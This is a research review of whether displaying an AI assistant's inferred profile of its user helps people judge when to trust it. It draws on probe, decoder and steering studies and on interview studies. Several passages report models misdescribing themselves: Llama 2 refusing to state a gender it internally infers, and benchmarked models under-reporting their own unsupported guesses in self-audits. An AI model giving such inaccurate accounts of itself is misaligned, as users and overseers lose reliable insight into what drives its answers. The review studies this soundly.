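# Does showing users an assistant's inferred profile of them improve trust calibration?

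## What an assistant's profile of its user is, and what it means for trust to be calibrated

AI assistants such as ChatGPT adapt their answers to the person asking. They draw partly on what the user has told them and partly on an inferred profile, or user model: the assistant's conclusions about the user's age, education, income, personality or goals, based on how they write and what they ask. Users rarely see this profile. Since 2023, a few researchers have proposed interfaces that display it, and have built some of them, partly in the hope that seeing the profile will help users better judge when to believe the assistant.

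*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of why a user might want to see an assistant's profile of them. The researchers asked a chatbot running on Llama 2, an open model from Meta, for the best way to get to Hawaii from Los Angeles. It suggested both direct and connecting flights. They then altered the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing an answer, to represent a user of low socioeconomic status. The chatbot now said that no direct flights were available.

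Airlines fly nonstop from Los Angeles to Honolulu every day. A travel agent who guessed that a customer was short of money might reasonably mention a cheaper connecting flight first, but should not claim that there is no nonstop flight. The customer would hear a false statement, with no sign that it came from a guess about their income.

This example shows that a profile can change a statement of fact, but not how often that happens in ordinary use. It is one answer to one of 120 test questions, from a small model released in 2023, and the researchers imposed the profile instead of waiting for one to form.

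### Four things a display could show

A company that decided to show users their profiles could choose from at least four different things, which can be inconsistent with one another.

Stored memories are the simplest kind of profile. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, define memory as the pieces of earlier input that a system extracts, keeps and retrieves to personalise a later answer. ChatGPT has a page where users can read and delete these memories. In the paper's running example, Alice asks for help with an email to her manager requesting sick leave. A memory of that conversation would record that she asked for the email, which she would recognise at once because she typed the request.

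Conclusions go beyond what the user said. From the same request, a language model can infer Alice's role at work, how she gets on with her manager and something about her health, none of which she mentioned. Monteiro and colleagues describe two hops, one from messages to facts and another from facts to attributes. Over-inference, meaning claims about a user that the available evidence does not support, occurs at the second hop. A written conclusion can include a confidence figure. One sample entry in their prototype describes the user as possibly feeling work pressure while sick, with 78% confidence. The prototype draws its conclusions afterward from an exported chat history, so the assistant may not have used the same conclusions when it answered Alice.

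The internal user model is the part of the profile held in the model's activations while it answers. Chen and colleagues changed this part in the Hawaii example, and it may never be expressed in words. Researchers read it with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that each identify one attribute from the activations. A display can show the result as a label and a percentage.

A user can also ask the assistant what it has inferred about them, but Chen and colleagues found the answers a poor guide. They used synthetic conversations in which they knew the supposed user's attributes. When they asked about the user's gender in a user message, Llama 2 declined to guess in 88% of conversations, replying that it could not make assumptions. Asking identified the gender correctly 10% of the time, compared with 94% for a probe. For education the figures were 60% and 96%. Yet when the researchers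 made the chatbot finish a sentence beginning "I think the gender of this user is", accuracy rose to 86%, so the model did have the information. A user who got the refusal would conclude that the chatbot had formed no view of their gender, and would usually be wrong. Newer models may answer such questions more freely, but their answers could still differ from whatever shapes their advice.

A displayed profile is faithful if it is the one that influences the assistant's answers, whether or not it is true of the user. In Chen and colleagues' user study, a man kept getting dresses as outfit suggestions, and the dashboard showed that the chatbot had classified him as female. The display was faithful even though the profile was wrong, and seeing that mistake is very useful to someone deciding whether to take the chatbot's advice.

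### The 2023 dashboard proposal

According to Weaver (2025), in *Inside the Black Box*, the idea of showing users a system's internal model of them began in 2023, when the computer scientist Fernanda Viégas asked ChatGPT in Portuguese, her native language, what to wear to a fancy work event. Portuguese usually forces a speaker to choose a gender for the person addressed. ChatGPT used the masculine and recommended a suit. When she suggested a dress, it agreed and switched to the feminine. Viégas told her long-time collaborator Martin Wattenberg, and the two began to wonder what else the system was inferring. Weaver quotes Wattenberg on a system that gives "diametrically opposed answers depending solely on who the user is".

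In May 2023, Viégas and Wattenberg argued in *The System Model and the User Model* that chatbots need instruments, as cars need fuel gauges and ovens need thermometers. They singled out two things to display. The System Model is the network's model of itself, for instance whether it is currently producing fiction or nonfiction. The User Model is the network's model of the person it is talking to. They wrote that a 53-year-old in London would want to know if the chatbot's fashion advice was meant for a teenager in Cleveland, and that the stakes would be higher in medicine or law. The User Model might include judgments as well as facts, as when Microsoft's Bing chatbot told someone that they had not been a good user.

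Their case rested on two conjectures. The first was that neural networks contain interpretable models of parts of the world. They called this controversial and granted that language models could plausibly be a haphazard collection of statistics instead, but they thought even partial models would be worth showing. The second was that simplified readings from such models would help people as a speedometer helps a driver. They had run no user studies and had no specific evidence of a User Model in any large system. A year later, Chen and colleagues, a team that included both of them, supplied such evidence, along with a working dashboard for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

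In their essay, Viégas and Wattenberg discuss calibrating trust with two examples: a Tesla's touchscreen, which shows the driver what the car has detected on the road, and a reading for fiction or nonfiction. Both bear directly on whether the machine is about to be wrong. If the screen shows an empty lane and there is a lorry in it, the driver should take the wheel. An estimate of the user's age is less direct, because it shows whom the advice is for but leaves the user to work out whether that makes the advice any worse.

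They also saw ways for a display to go wrong. A programmer who sees the system's estimate of their skill might feel reassured or insulted. They were less worried about a display being unstable. The cars on a Tesla's screen sometimes flicker between lanes at a stop light, which they considered a healthy reminder that the model is imperfect. Weaver reports that participants at a 2025 workshop at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center were concerned that interfaces often simplify complex systems in ways that obscure them. Two years after the original essay, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) wrote in *Dashboards for AI* that the question of which internal states would help users, and when, was still "wide open".

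### Trust, reliance and calibration

Automation researchers had settled on definitions of trust and reliance long before chatbots. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, which with an assistant means acting on its answers. Intentions and circumstances can affect whether trust leads to reliance. For example, an operator may trust a machine but lack the time to engage it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, note that people may also have to rely on a system they trust little.

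People's stated trust in an AI can differ from how much they rely on it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores on a trust questionnaire correlated at 0.425 with how far they followed an AI's advice, which leaves more than four fifths of the variation in following advice unexplained. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, whatever they think of it. A profile display could therefore raise trust ratings without changing behaviour, or the reverse, so measuring its effect on one doesn't establish its effect on the other.

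Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. They say overtrust leads to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until they ran aground. Distrust leads to disuse, as in the paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers. Lee and See had ships, aircraft and factories in mind, so applying their terms to a chatbot's profile of its user extends their work.

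They distinguished the overall level of trust from its resolution, which is how finely trust varies with differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in what the machine can do produces only a small change in how much people trust it. For an assistant, the corresponding ability is telling its good answers from its bad ones. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) illustrates how resolution can be good even when the level is badly wrong. Someone who is 100% confident in every correct answer and 99% confident in every wrong one tells them apart perfectly but is wildly overconfident.

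A user's overall level of trust can also be right even when the user can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose an assistant gets 70 of 100 answers right, and a user accepts 70 of the 100 at random. The acceptance rate matches the assistant's accuracy, but on average the user accepts 49 of the 70 right answers and 21 of the 30 wrong ones, or 70% of each. The acceptance gap measures how well a user tells them apart, by subtracting the share of wrong answers the user accepts from the share of right answers the user accepts. It averages zero for the user who accepts at random and is 100 points for one who accepts every right answer and no wrong ones.

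### A display that reassures and a display that informs

In this example, which uses invented numbers, three users have the assistant that is right on 70 answers out of 100, and they differ only in what they see beside the chat. "Good decisions" are the right answers a user accepts plus the wrong answers they reject.

| | Right answers accepted (of 70) | Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | Total accepted | Acceptance gap | Good decisions |
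|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 60 (86%) | 20 (67%) | 80 | 19 points | 70 |
| Display that only reassures | 66 (94%) | 24 (80%) | 90 | 14 points | 72 |
| Display that informs | 58 (83%) | 9 (30%) | 67 | 53 points | 79 |

The reassuring display might be a friendly panel that describes the user well but has no bearing on the answers. The user warms to the assistant, accepts 90 of its 100 answers instead of 80, and would presumably give it a higher trust rating, so a survey would show an improvement. But the user's trust is now less well calibrated. The assistant gets only 70 answers right, so the user was already accepting too many, and the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers has shrunk from 19 points to 14.

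With the informing display, the user accepts two fewer right answers and eleven fewer wrong ones, so total acceptance drops from 80 to 67. On a trust questionnaire, this display could easily look like the one that failed.

Counting good decisions also fails to reveal the problem with the reassuring display. The score rises from 70 to 72, because accepting more answers from an assistant that is mostly right usually helps. But the user accepts six more right answers and four more wrong ones, so the display does net harm if a wrong answer does more than one and a half times as much harm as a right one does good.

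As a user approaches accepting everything, both shares approach 100%, so the acceptance gap shrinks even if the user is no worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The measure d′, from signal detection theory, converts each share to a z-score before subtracting. For the three rows, it is about 0.64, 0.74 and 1.47. By this measure, the reassured user tells right answers from wrong ones roughly as well as before and has mainly become more willing to accept answers. The same display helps on both measures.

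An experiment on explanations of advice, rather than profiles, found something close to the reassuring pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised participants' acceptance of correct AI advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, which is no reliable difference. The combined score for appropriate reliance still improved, but the paper cautions against taking this as evidence that explanations help people tell correct advice from incorrect.

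### Later measures of appropriate reliance

Acceptance has another blind spot. If the user already had the same answer in mind, accepting it shows agreement and says little about reliance. Raees and Papangelis trace the usual remedy to Schemmer and colleagues, who in 2023 defined appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference. Participants answer a question, see the AI's advice and then answer again, and the measures count only certain cases in which the person and the AI started out apart. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out the two formulas:

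- Relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice ÷ (switches to correct advice + failures to switch to it)
- Relative self-reliance = times the user keeps a correct answer against wrong advice ÷ (those times + times the user gives it up)

Suppose a user starts out wrong on 20 questions where the advice is right, and switches to the advice on 12 of them. Relative AI reliance is 0.60. On another 15 questions the user is right and the advice is wrong, and the user keeps their answer on 9, so relative self-reliance is also 0.60. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) combines the two by dividing the rate of following correct advice by the rate of following wrong advice, which here gives 0.60 / 0.40, or 1.5. A value of 1 would mean the user switches at the same rate whether the advice is right or wrong.

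Researchers have not agreed on which measures to use. Ten of the 22 experiments in the review use these measures, and ten use an older approach that looks only at whether people end up following right or wrong advice. The remaining two look at how far the technology dominates the decision, for better or worse. The two-step procedure also fits an everyday assistant poorly, because a traveller who asks how to get to Hawaii may have no first answer.

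### What has to hold for a display to help

Lee and See warned that making information available does not by itself ensure appropriate trust. A profile display can produce the outcome in the table's third row only if several steps succeed in order, which the traveller example illustrates. In that example, a panel beside the chat might read "socioeconomic status: low".

For the panel to help, it has to be faithful, meaning that "low" is the value steering the answer. If the panel read "middle" while the activations represented "low", the traveller would be falsely reassured. The traveller also has to read the panel, and keep reading it if the values shift during the conversation. The profile has to bear on whether the answer is good, as it does here, where a different profile leads to a different claim about flights. Even a faithful panel would not help if the traveller had asked for the boiling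 point of water. Finally, the traveller has to act, by checking an airline's website or by changing the setting and asking again, because noticing the label and taking offence does not help someone who still believes the answer.

These conditions multiply. If each held in 80% of cases, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold in about 41%.

The link between the profile and the quality of the answer seems the hardest to establish. Many answers don't depend on the profile, and one that does may be better for it, as when a beginner gets a plainer explanation. The user has to know whether the tailoring improved the answer or made it worse. Research on explanations gives some reason for pessimism. The experiments surveyed in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) rarely found that explaining an AI's advice led people to follow it when it was right and reject it when it was wrong, and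 many found that explanations made matters worse. On the other hand, *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study of how people cope with language models' errors, found that misplaced trust can persist when users know little about a subject and nothing in the answer seems odd to them. A profile label reading "low" next to a claim about flights might alert such users to a problem.

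A profile can also lead users to trust an assistant more than its answers justify. Lee and See use "functional specificity" to mean trust that attaches to the particular thing a machine does well. Skill at inferring from someone's prose that they went to university is weak evidence of knowing the flight schedule. Chen and colleagues report that "users calibrated trust based on the accuracy of the user model", meaning that trust rose when the profile matched the person. In Lee and See's sense, that is calibration only to the extent that a correct profile predicts correct answers. Sometimes it does, since an assistant that has the user's country wrong is likely to give bad legal advice. But if the traveller to Hawaii really is poor, the panel is both faithful and true, and a traveller impressed by its accuracy would trust the chatbot more even as it falsely denied that the direct flight exists.

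## Technical tests of whether the displayed profile can be believed

Researchers have tested displayed profiles against three standards, and the same profile can pass one and fail another. In Chen and colleagues' study, for example, the dashboard labelled a man as female, which was incorrect but accurately showed what the chatbot had inferred about him.

| Standard | What researchers compare the profile with | How a panel reading "female" could fail |
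|---|---|---|
| Who the user is | The user's own account | The user is a man |
| What the model believes | What the model writes or answers about the user | The model writes "he" in a biography of the user |
| What the model acts on | How the advice changes when researchers change the attribute inside the model | The model suggests the same outfits whichever gender it represents |

We say as shorthand that a model "believes" its user is female if its answers about the user presuppose it. A faithful display only has to meet one of the three standards, which is to match what the model acts on.

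Researchers ran these tests on models without showing the profiles to users. The results help show whether a faithful display is feasible, but they don't show how people would use one. Most of the models are fairly small open ones, because outsiders can't read the activations of closed models.

### How a linear probe reads an attribute

The probes in Chen and colleagues' 2024 dashboard are the simplest version. To get conversations with known user traits, the team had language models role-play users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. They ran each conversation through LLaMa2Chat-13B, the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, and appended an unfinished sentence such as "I think the age of this user is". Then they recorded the activations at the last word, which at each layer of the network are a list of several thousand numbers.

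A probe is a logistic classifier that takes this list as input. For the category "child" it computes:

p(child) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Each category has its own probe, so age needs four (child, adolescent, adult and older adult). The panel shows the probes' outputs as percentages.

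On role-played conversations that the team had held back from training, the probes identified the user's category correctly 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the attribute. However, a language model played these users, and a model playing a child probably gives more hints about its age than a real child does. The team ran a separate, harder test with live participants.

In slides for a talk, Viégas (2024) also asked whether the chatbot has "a world model or a word model". Given the message "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", the socioeconomic probe predicts a wealthy user. The probe may have detected the chatbot's conclusion that the user is wealthy, or only an association between the brand name and money. A chauffeur asking how to polish an employer's Rolls-Royce would be a good test case.

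The appended sentence is another weak point. It raises a question the user never asked, so it may prompt the model to infer an age that played no part in its reply. *Do LLMs change their minds about their users and know it*, a small project on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, used the same method for age and reached 95% accuracy with some probes. A reader objected that the added sentence and the conversation topics might be leaking the answer.

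Chen and colleagues also trained a second set of probes, called control probes, on the activations at the end of the user's last message, just before the chatbot starts to reply. To change the chatbot's inferred profile of the user, they added a multiple of a probe's weights to the activations. The control probes changed the answers more reliably than the reading probes did. If a dashboard displays a reading probe's output but uses a control probe when the user edits the profile, the edit adjusts a slightly different quantity from the one displayed.

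### Reading what the model believes

Training a probe on users' true attributes can make a displayed profile misleading. Training rewards the probe for finding any information about those attributes in the model's activations, including information the model does not use when it answers. If the model has mistaken a woman for a man, the probe may still report that she is a woman.

In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at the research lab Transluce targeted what they call the model's revealed belief about the user. They continued a conversation with a question whose answer would reveal that belief. If someone asks where to renew a driver's license and the model names an office in Tokyo, it has assumed they live in Japan. For gender, the researchers asked for a Wikipedia-style information box or an obituary of the user, and had another language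 model classify the result.

To read such beliefs from activations, they trained a second copy of the model, called a decoder, to answer questions about the first. The decoder receives the first copy's activations in place of a row of dummy tokens, followed by a question in ordinary English, such as what nationality the model has inferred for the user. To build the training data, the researchers started with synthetic prompts in which the system prompt (the operator's hidden instructions) disclosed something about the user, such as that they exercise a few times a month. The user then asked a question whose answer depended on this, such as how many calories to eat. The researchers kept an example only if the model's answer reflected the disclosed attribute. They gave the decoder activations only from the user's question, so that it couldn't copy the attribute from the system prompt. Unlike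 a set of probes, one decoder can answer questions about attributes that were not in its training data.

The next test used PRISM, a collection of real chatbot conversations whose participants had reported their own demographics. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the decoder matched participants' actual gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on participants' actual gender did. A panel built on this decoder would mislabel the gender of about four in ten users, but it would reflect the model's belief more accurately.

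Even the 73% is favourable, because the researchers had dropped conversations in which the information box and the obituary implied different genders, leaving only cases where the model's inference was stable. For the other attributes, and for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, they found no questions that didn't bias the answer, so they could only compare the decoder's output with the user's true attributes.

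Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, obtain the model's beliefs more directly. They ask the model multiple-choice questions about the user, varying the wording and rotating the options, and read off the probability it gives each option letter. This yields a usable answer even where the model would refuse in free text. Their 13 attributes include income, education, political orientation and how much the user trusts AI.

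Their method compresses these beliefs into a small state that researchers can both read and write back. It uses two frozen copies of the same model:

1. The teacher reads the conversation. A learned matrix compresses its activations at one layer by a factor of 32, to 128 numbers.
2. The student sees a multiple-choice question about the user and never sees the conversation. A second learned matrix adds the 128 numbers to its activations.
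3. Training adjusts only the two matrices, until the student answers as the model would after reading the conversation.

The objective is to make the two sets of answers as close as possible, averaged over conversations c and attributes a:

L = E over c, a of D_KL( b_a(c) ‖ b̂_a(c) )

Here b_a(c) is the model's belief after reading the conversation, b̂_a(c) is the student's, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% to low, middle and high income. A student that predicts 50%, 40% and 10% has a loss of about 0.02, and one that predicts 10%, 30% and 60% has a loss of about 0.90. Because the student receives no other information about the conversation, anything it gets right about this particular user must come from the 128 numbers.

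### A warning about testing on obvious cues

Holmov and colleagues used their data to check a common way of training probes, basing their version on *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025). They built 15,000 prompts by putting an explicit cue about the user before an ordinary task, and trained probes on the resulting activations. They scored the probes by macro-F1, which gives rare and common categories equal weight and has a perfect score of 1.

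| Probes on Llama-3.1-8B | Score on explicit cues | Score on natural conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on explicit cues | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Trained on beliefs from natural conversations | 0.72 | 0.70 |

On two other models, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B, the scores of probes trained on explicit cues fell from 0.98 to 0.39 and 0.40, respectively. A developer who tested a profile display only on scripted users could therefore see a nearly perfect score and release a display that often misreports what the model has inferred about real users.

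The comparison somewhat favours the probes in the second row, because the "right" answer in the natural conversations is the model's own multiple-choice belief, which those probes had learned to predict. The explicit cues were also cruder than Chen and colleagues' role-played conversations, so 0.43 is not an estimate for the 2024 dashboard. But the second set's advantage can't explain why those probes did about as well on unfamiliar material as on the kind they were trained on, while the first set lost more than half its score. Even the better probes reached only about 0.70.

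A further problem for a display is that models have a default user profile before the user has revealed anything. Holmov and colleagues measured this default by averaging the compressed states across conversations. In all three models, it was a European man with a middle income and no politics, though confidence in each attribute was low. But when Choi and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 for a third-person story about the user, the main character was almost always female. The two groups used versions of the same model, so its default for the user's gender seems to depend on how researchers elicit it.

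A user who opened a new chat and saw "male, European, middle income" might reasonably ask where the assistant got that. Choi and colleagues kept an example in their training data only if the disclosed information raised the attribute's probability. A profile panel could follow a similar rule and leave an attribute blank until the conversation has changed its estimate.

### Whether the model acts on what it believes

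The direct way to test the profile is to change what the model has inferred about the user and see whether its answers change. Holmov and colleagues took the average 128-number state for, say, users the model inferred to be male, subtracted it from the average for those it inferred to be female, and injected the difference. Across 86 such changes on Llama-3.1-8B, this switched 78% of the model's answers to the new value. Ordinary steering, which applies the same method to the uncompressed activations, switched 21%, and a random vector of the same size switched 13%. The advantage over ordinary steering was smaller on the other two models.

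These are mostly changes in multiple-choice answers about the user, so they are better evidence of what the assistant infers about the user than of how it advises them. For everyday requests, the paper gives only examples, such as a changed film recommendation.

Changing one attribute also flipped answers about the other twelve 37% of the time on average, or more than four of the twelve. Some of these flips may be sensible, since someone who revises a guess about income might also revise one about education. But a user who corrects one row of an editable panel would probably not expect several others to change, and would not know they had unless the panel showed the changes.

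Choi and colleagues compared decoders that read activations from a single middle layer with decoders that read them from all layers, and neither design was clearly better at reading. They then adjusted the activations until each decoder reported a different attribute, and checked whether the model's behaviour changed to match. It generally did with the all-layer decoder, but with the middle-layer decoder the model behaved much as before, a fault that a good reading score would not have revealed. In a product with this fault, a user might change "female" to "male", see the panel update at once and still be shown dresses.

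Nobody in these experiments asked for ordinary advice. Yan, Wu and Le (2026) tested such requests in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, so their study is closer to what a display needs. They wrote pairs of conversations that differed only in demographic hints, such as a mention of Kwanzaa or the phrase "no cap", and ended each conversation with a request for five films. For each pair, they measured how much the hints changed the activations, at the layers that carry the effect, and how much they changed the recommendations.

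Where the hints strongly affected the films recommended, the two measurements tended to correlate across the 50 pairs, by as much as 0.87. Hints that the user was Black or a child changed the recommendations on all five models, but hints that the user was white changed them on none. For the white hints, the correlation with how far the recommendations moved never exceeded 0.34, partly because they moved so little that there was hardly any variation to correlate with. A panel reading "race: white" could therefore be correct about both the user and what the model had inferred, yet have no bearing on the films recommended.

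The measurement would be hard to use in a product as it stands, because it compares each conversation with a copy from which the researchers have removed the hints. An assistant talking to a real user has no such copy to compare against.

A profile that lists each attribute separately may also mislead. When Yan and colleagues combined two kinds of hint, the recommendations changed 28% to 38% less than the sum of the separate effects. In one model, hints that the user was Black rather than white raised the share of films with racially stereotyped content by 26 percentage points if other hints suggested a woman, but by only 10 points if they suggested a man. Interactions of this kind were rare and differed between models, but a user couldn't work them out from a list of labels.

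A user who dislikes what a panel shows might correct the assistant or tell it to ignore the attribute, but neither is sure to work. Neplenbroek and colleagues tested three models and found that, for several demographic groups, stereotypical hints still influenced what the model inferred about the user even when the user had identified with a different group at the start. Yan and colleagues found that telling a model to ignore demographics occasionally increased stereotyping. Removing the relevant direction from the model's activations worked at least as well as the instruction, but for some models and attributes it could not remove one influence without disturbing another.

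### Profiles in free text

Probes cover only the attributes that researchers chose to include. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at Anthropic that doesn't have this restriction. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The researchers train both models to make the reconstruction accurate, so the description has to contain much of the activation's information. The descriptions include users' gender and occupation when these can be inferred from the context.

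The descriptions also exposed a mistaken inference about users in a large commercial model. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to people who had written in English. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred, well before it began its reply, that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers then found that the likely cause was training examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language. Nobody would have thought to probe for this inference, but a panel that displayed it would have been very informative about why the model replied in Russian, even though it was wrong about the user.

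The drawback is that the descriptions often contain false details about the text the model has just read, and the rate of false claims did not fall with training. Broad themes are more reliable than specifics, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions for several neighbouring words. An auditor at Anthropic can allow for this by checking the descriptions against the transcript. An ordinary user who read a fluent paragraph about themselves with one invented detail could not tell whether the error was in the assistant's profile of them or only in the description.

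*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi et al., 2025) offers a possible compromise. Its decoder must pass the activations through a short list of concepts before it answers questions about them, so a reader can check the answer against that list.

### Asking the assistant for its profile

The simplest display would need no access to activations. The user would ask the assistant what it has inferred about them, and the assistant would list its inferences.

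Chen and colleagues recorded Llama 2 refusing to answer, and using a larger model did not fix this problem. On real conversations, Choi and colleagues' decoder identified gender correctly 47% of the time for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Asking that model directly succeeded 26% of the time in free text and 6% with a multiple-choice question. Both ways of asking did much worse than with the 8-billion-parameter version. The researchers suggest that asking may become less reliable as models improve, but two models from one family are weak evidence for a trend.

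Users can at least see when a model refuses to answer. The 3-billion-parameter Llama in *Do LLMs change their minds about their users and know it* did answer when asked for the user's age group, but usually with "child", whatever the conversation, even though probes identified the right group from its activations with high accuracy.

Reading the assistant's reasoning doesn't help much either. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave recent Claude models the names, email addresses and jobs of 280 people, real and invented, and set tasks to which the user's identity was irrelevant. When the supposed user was a well-known figure in AI, Claude was less confident that it would act as it had said it would, by 1.4 percentage points on average and by 5.0 for one researcher. It mentioned who the user was in its reasoning in 118 of 14,066 trials, or 0.84%. These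 effects are small, and the researchers could see only summaries of the models' reasoning. In a separate comparison, Gemini 3.5 Flash mentioned the user in 63% of its reasoning traces, so users could learn much more about the profile from the visible reasoning of some companies' assistants than from that of others.

In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) present MirageBench, the largest test of what models claim about users. They gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people, typically a job and a hobby or two, and set six tasks, such as choosing a birthday gift, writing a dating profile and describing the person's apartment. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, then sorted 143,616 claims about these people into four groups: restatements of the facts, reasonable one-step inferences, stereotypes and fabrications. The last two groups count as over-inference.

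Every model over-inferred, at rates from 35% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 49% (Qwen3-8B). The single judge seems reliable enough for this purpose, since a human annotator who checked a sample of 400 claims agreed with it 95% of the time on whether a claim was over-inference.

Over-inference differs from error, because an unsupported guess counts as over-inference even if it is true. The rate also depends heavily on the task, from 27% for gifts to 58% for apartments. Describing an unseen home requires making up details, so a model's mention of "warm lighting" may not reflect a stable inference about the user's lamps. The over-inference rates of 35% to 49% are therefore a poor estimate of how much of a displayed profile would be baseless.

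Sun and colleagues also asked the models to list everything they could infer from the three facts and give the evidence, a task much closer to a request for a profile. The same judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of these inferences incorrect. "Incorrect" and "unsupported" may not be equally strict tests, but the gap between the two results is wide. An assistant could give its user a short, careful profile and then write a letter of recommendation full of achievements that appear nowhere in it. The profile would describe the user accurately enough but would be a poor guide to what the assistant does.

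A display might instead have the assistant estimate how much of its own output is guesswork. Sun and colleagues had the models audit their own output after each task. Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between the over-inference they reported and the over-inference the judge found was −0.60, so models that reported less tended to be the ones in which the judge found more. Qwen3-8B reported 13% where the judge found 49%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 43% where the judge found 35%.

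With only 12 models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.90 to +0.06, which includes zero. Much of the result also depends on two models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini. Without them, the published figures give a correlation of about −0.33. The safer interpretation is that models apply different standards when rating their own output, so their self-reported rates can't be compared. An assistant that labels half of its profile as guesswork may be more careful than one that labels a tenth.

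Self-audits are more informative for comparing responses from the same model. Sun and colleagues split each model's 900 responses at the median rate of over-inference, then measured how often a response from the worse half had a higher self-reported rate than one from the better half. Chance would give 50%. The twelve models scored between 58% and 83%, and nine scored above 75%. An assistant could therefore usefully flag which of its answers rely most on guesses about the user, as long as nobody reads the flag as an absolute measure.

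Stored profiles can also become outdated. In a pilot with two invented people, Sun and colleagues had models update a stored profile over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's profile grew from about 19 inferred attributes to 125. It kept "urban professional lifestyle" after the user described visiting a big city for the first time, and the researchers saw no model withdraw an inference because the user had contradicted it. This is partly because their instructions told the models to retain earlier attributes. Activations seem to adjust faster. In *Do LLMs change their minds about their users and know it*, the probes usually registered a new age group within one or two turns when a different person took over the chat unannounced. Both tests are small, but they suggest that a stored profile could keep showing inferences about the user that no longer shape the model's responses.

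Training might make self-descriptions more faithful. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models to describe what internal features represent. A copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 out of 100 when describing that model's features, while Qwen3-8B, a different model of similar size, scored 70 on the same features. An approach without fine-tuning scored 40. None of the features was chosen to represent a user, so it is a guess that the method would work for profiles. The training also needs reference descriptions of the features, which came from existing tools for interpreting activations. A company that wanted to train its assistant to report its inferred profile faithfully would therefore first need another way to find out what that profile is.

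## Interview studies of people who saw their own profile

Several research teams have shown people a profile of themselves and asked what they thought of it. Only one of these studies, by Chen and colleagues, took the profile from the activations of the chatbot that participants were talking to. It used TalkTuner, a dashboard the team had built on Llama 2. This study comes closest to an assistant that displays its own profile of the user, though the assistant was a research prototype and each person used it for one session.

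### The TalkTuner study

The researchers recruited 19 people, 11 women and 8 men. All had a degree, including 9 with a doctorate, and 16 were students or researchers. Only two were over 35. Everyone had used a chatbot before.

Each participant asked the chatbot for help with three things: an outfit for a friend's birthday party, a holiday itinerary and an exercise plan. They used a different interface for each. The first was an ordinary chat window. The second added the dashboard's panel, which showed the chatbot's current guesses about the four attributes. The third also had buttons for overriding the guesses. When a participant overrode one, the chatbot answered again. The researchers shuffled the tasks across the interfaces, asked participants to think aloud, and interviewed them at the end.

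After six turns of conversation, the panel matched participants' own accounts of their age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. The researchers had not asked about socioeconomic status. Eight participants expressed surprise that the chatbot had such a profile and that it was so accurate.

The 78% is less impressive than it sounds. The panel had one age category for everyone from 18 to 64 and one education category for "college and beyond". A panel that labeled every participant a college-educated adult woman would have been right about 86% of the time across the group, assuming neither of the two over 35 was past 64. The real panel had a harder task because it started from "unknown" and had only a chat about party clothes or holidays to work from. Still, a fixed label might have impressed participants just as much. The study had no sham profile, meaning one that is random or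 belongs to someone else, so it doesn't show whether participants were impressed by the panel's accuracy.

The panel was also more accurate for men. Over all turns, including the early ones when it had little information, it was right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. Chen and colleagues read the chats to find out why. Six women had conversations of more than four turns, and the panel misclassified three of them. It labelled two as men with some schooling, one after she asked for camping ideas and the other after she said she owned no dresses. It changed the third woman's label to male after she mentioned that she enjoyed outdoor activities. The researchers acknowledge that the gap may be due to chance with so few people, but the three errors look like stereotyping.

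### Trust that followed the profile

Ten of the 19 participants linked their trust in the chatbot to the accuracy of its profile of them. One said that a correct profile made them trust the chatbot more because it seemed to have the right idea of what they were looking for. Chen and colleagues concluded from comments like this that users calibrated their trust.

The study could not confirm that, because nobody scored the chatbot's answers. It is hard to see how anyone could have scored the outfits. Itineraries and exercise plans contain claims that someone could check, such as whether a ferry runs, but the study did not use them.

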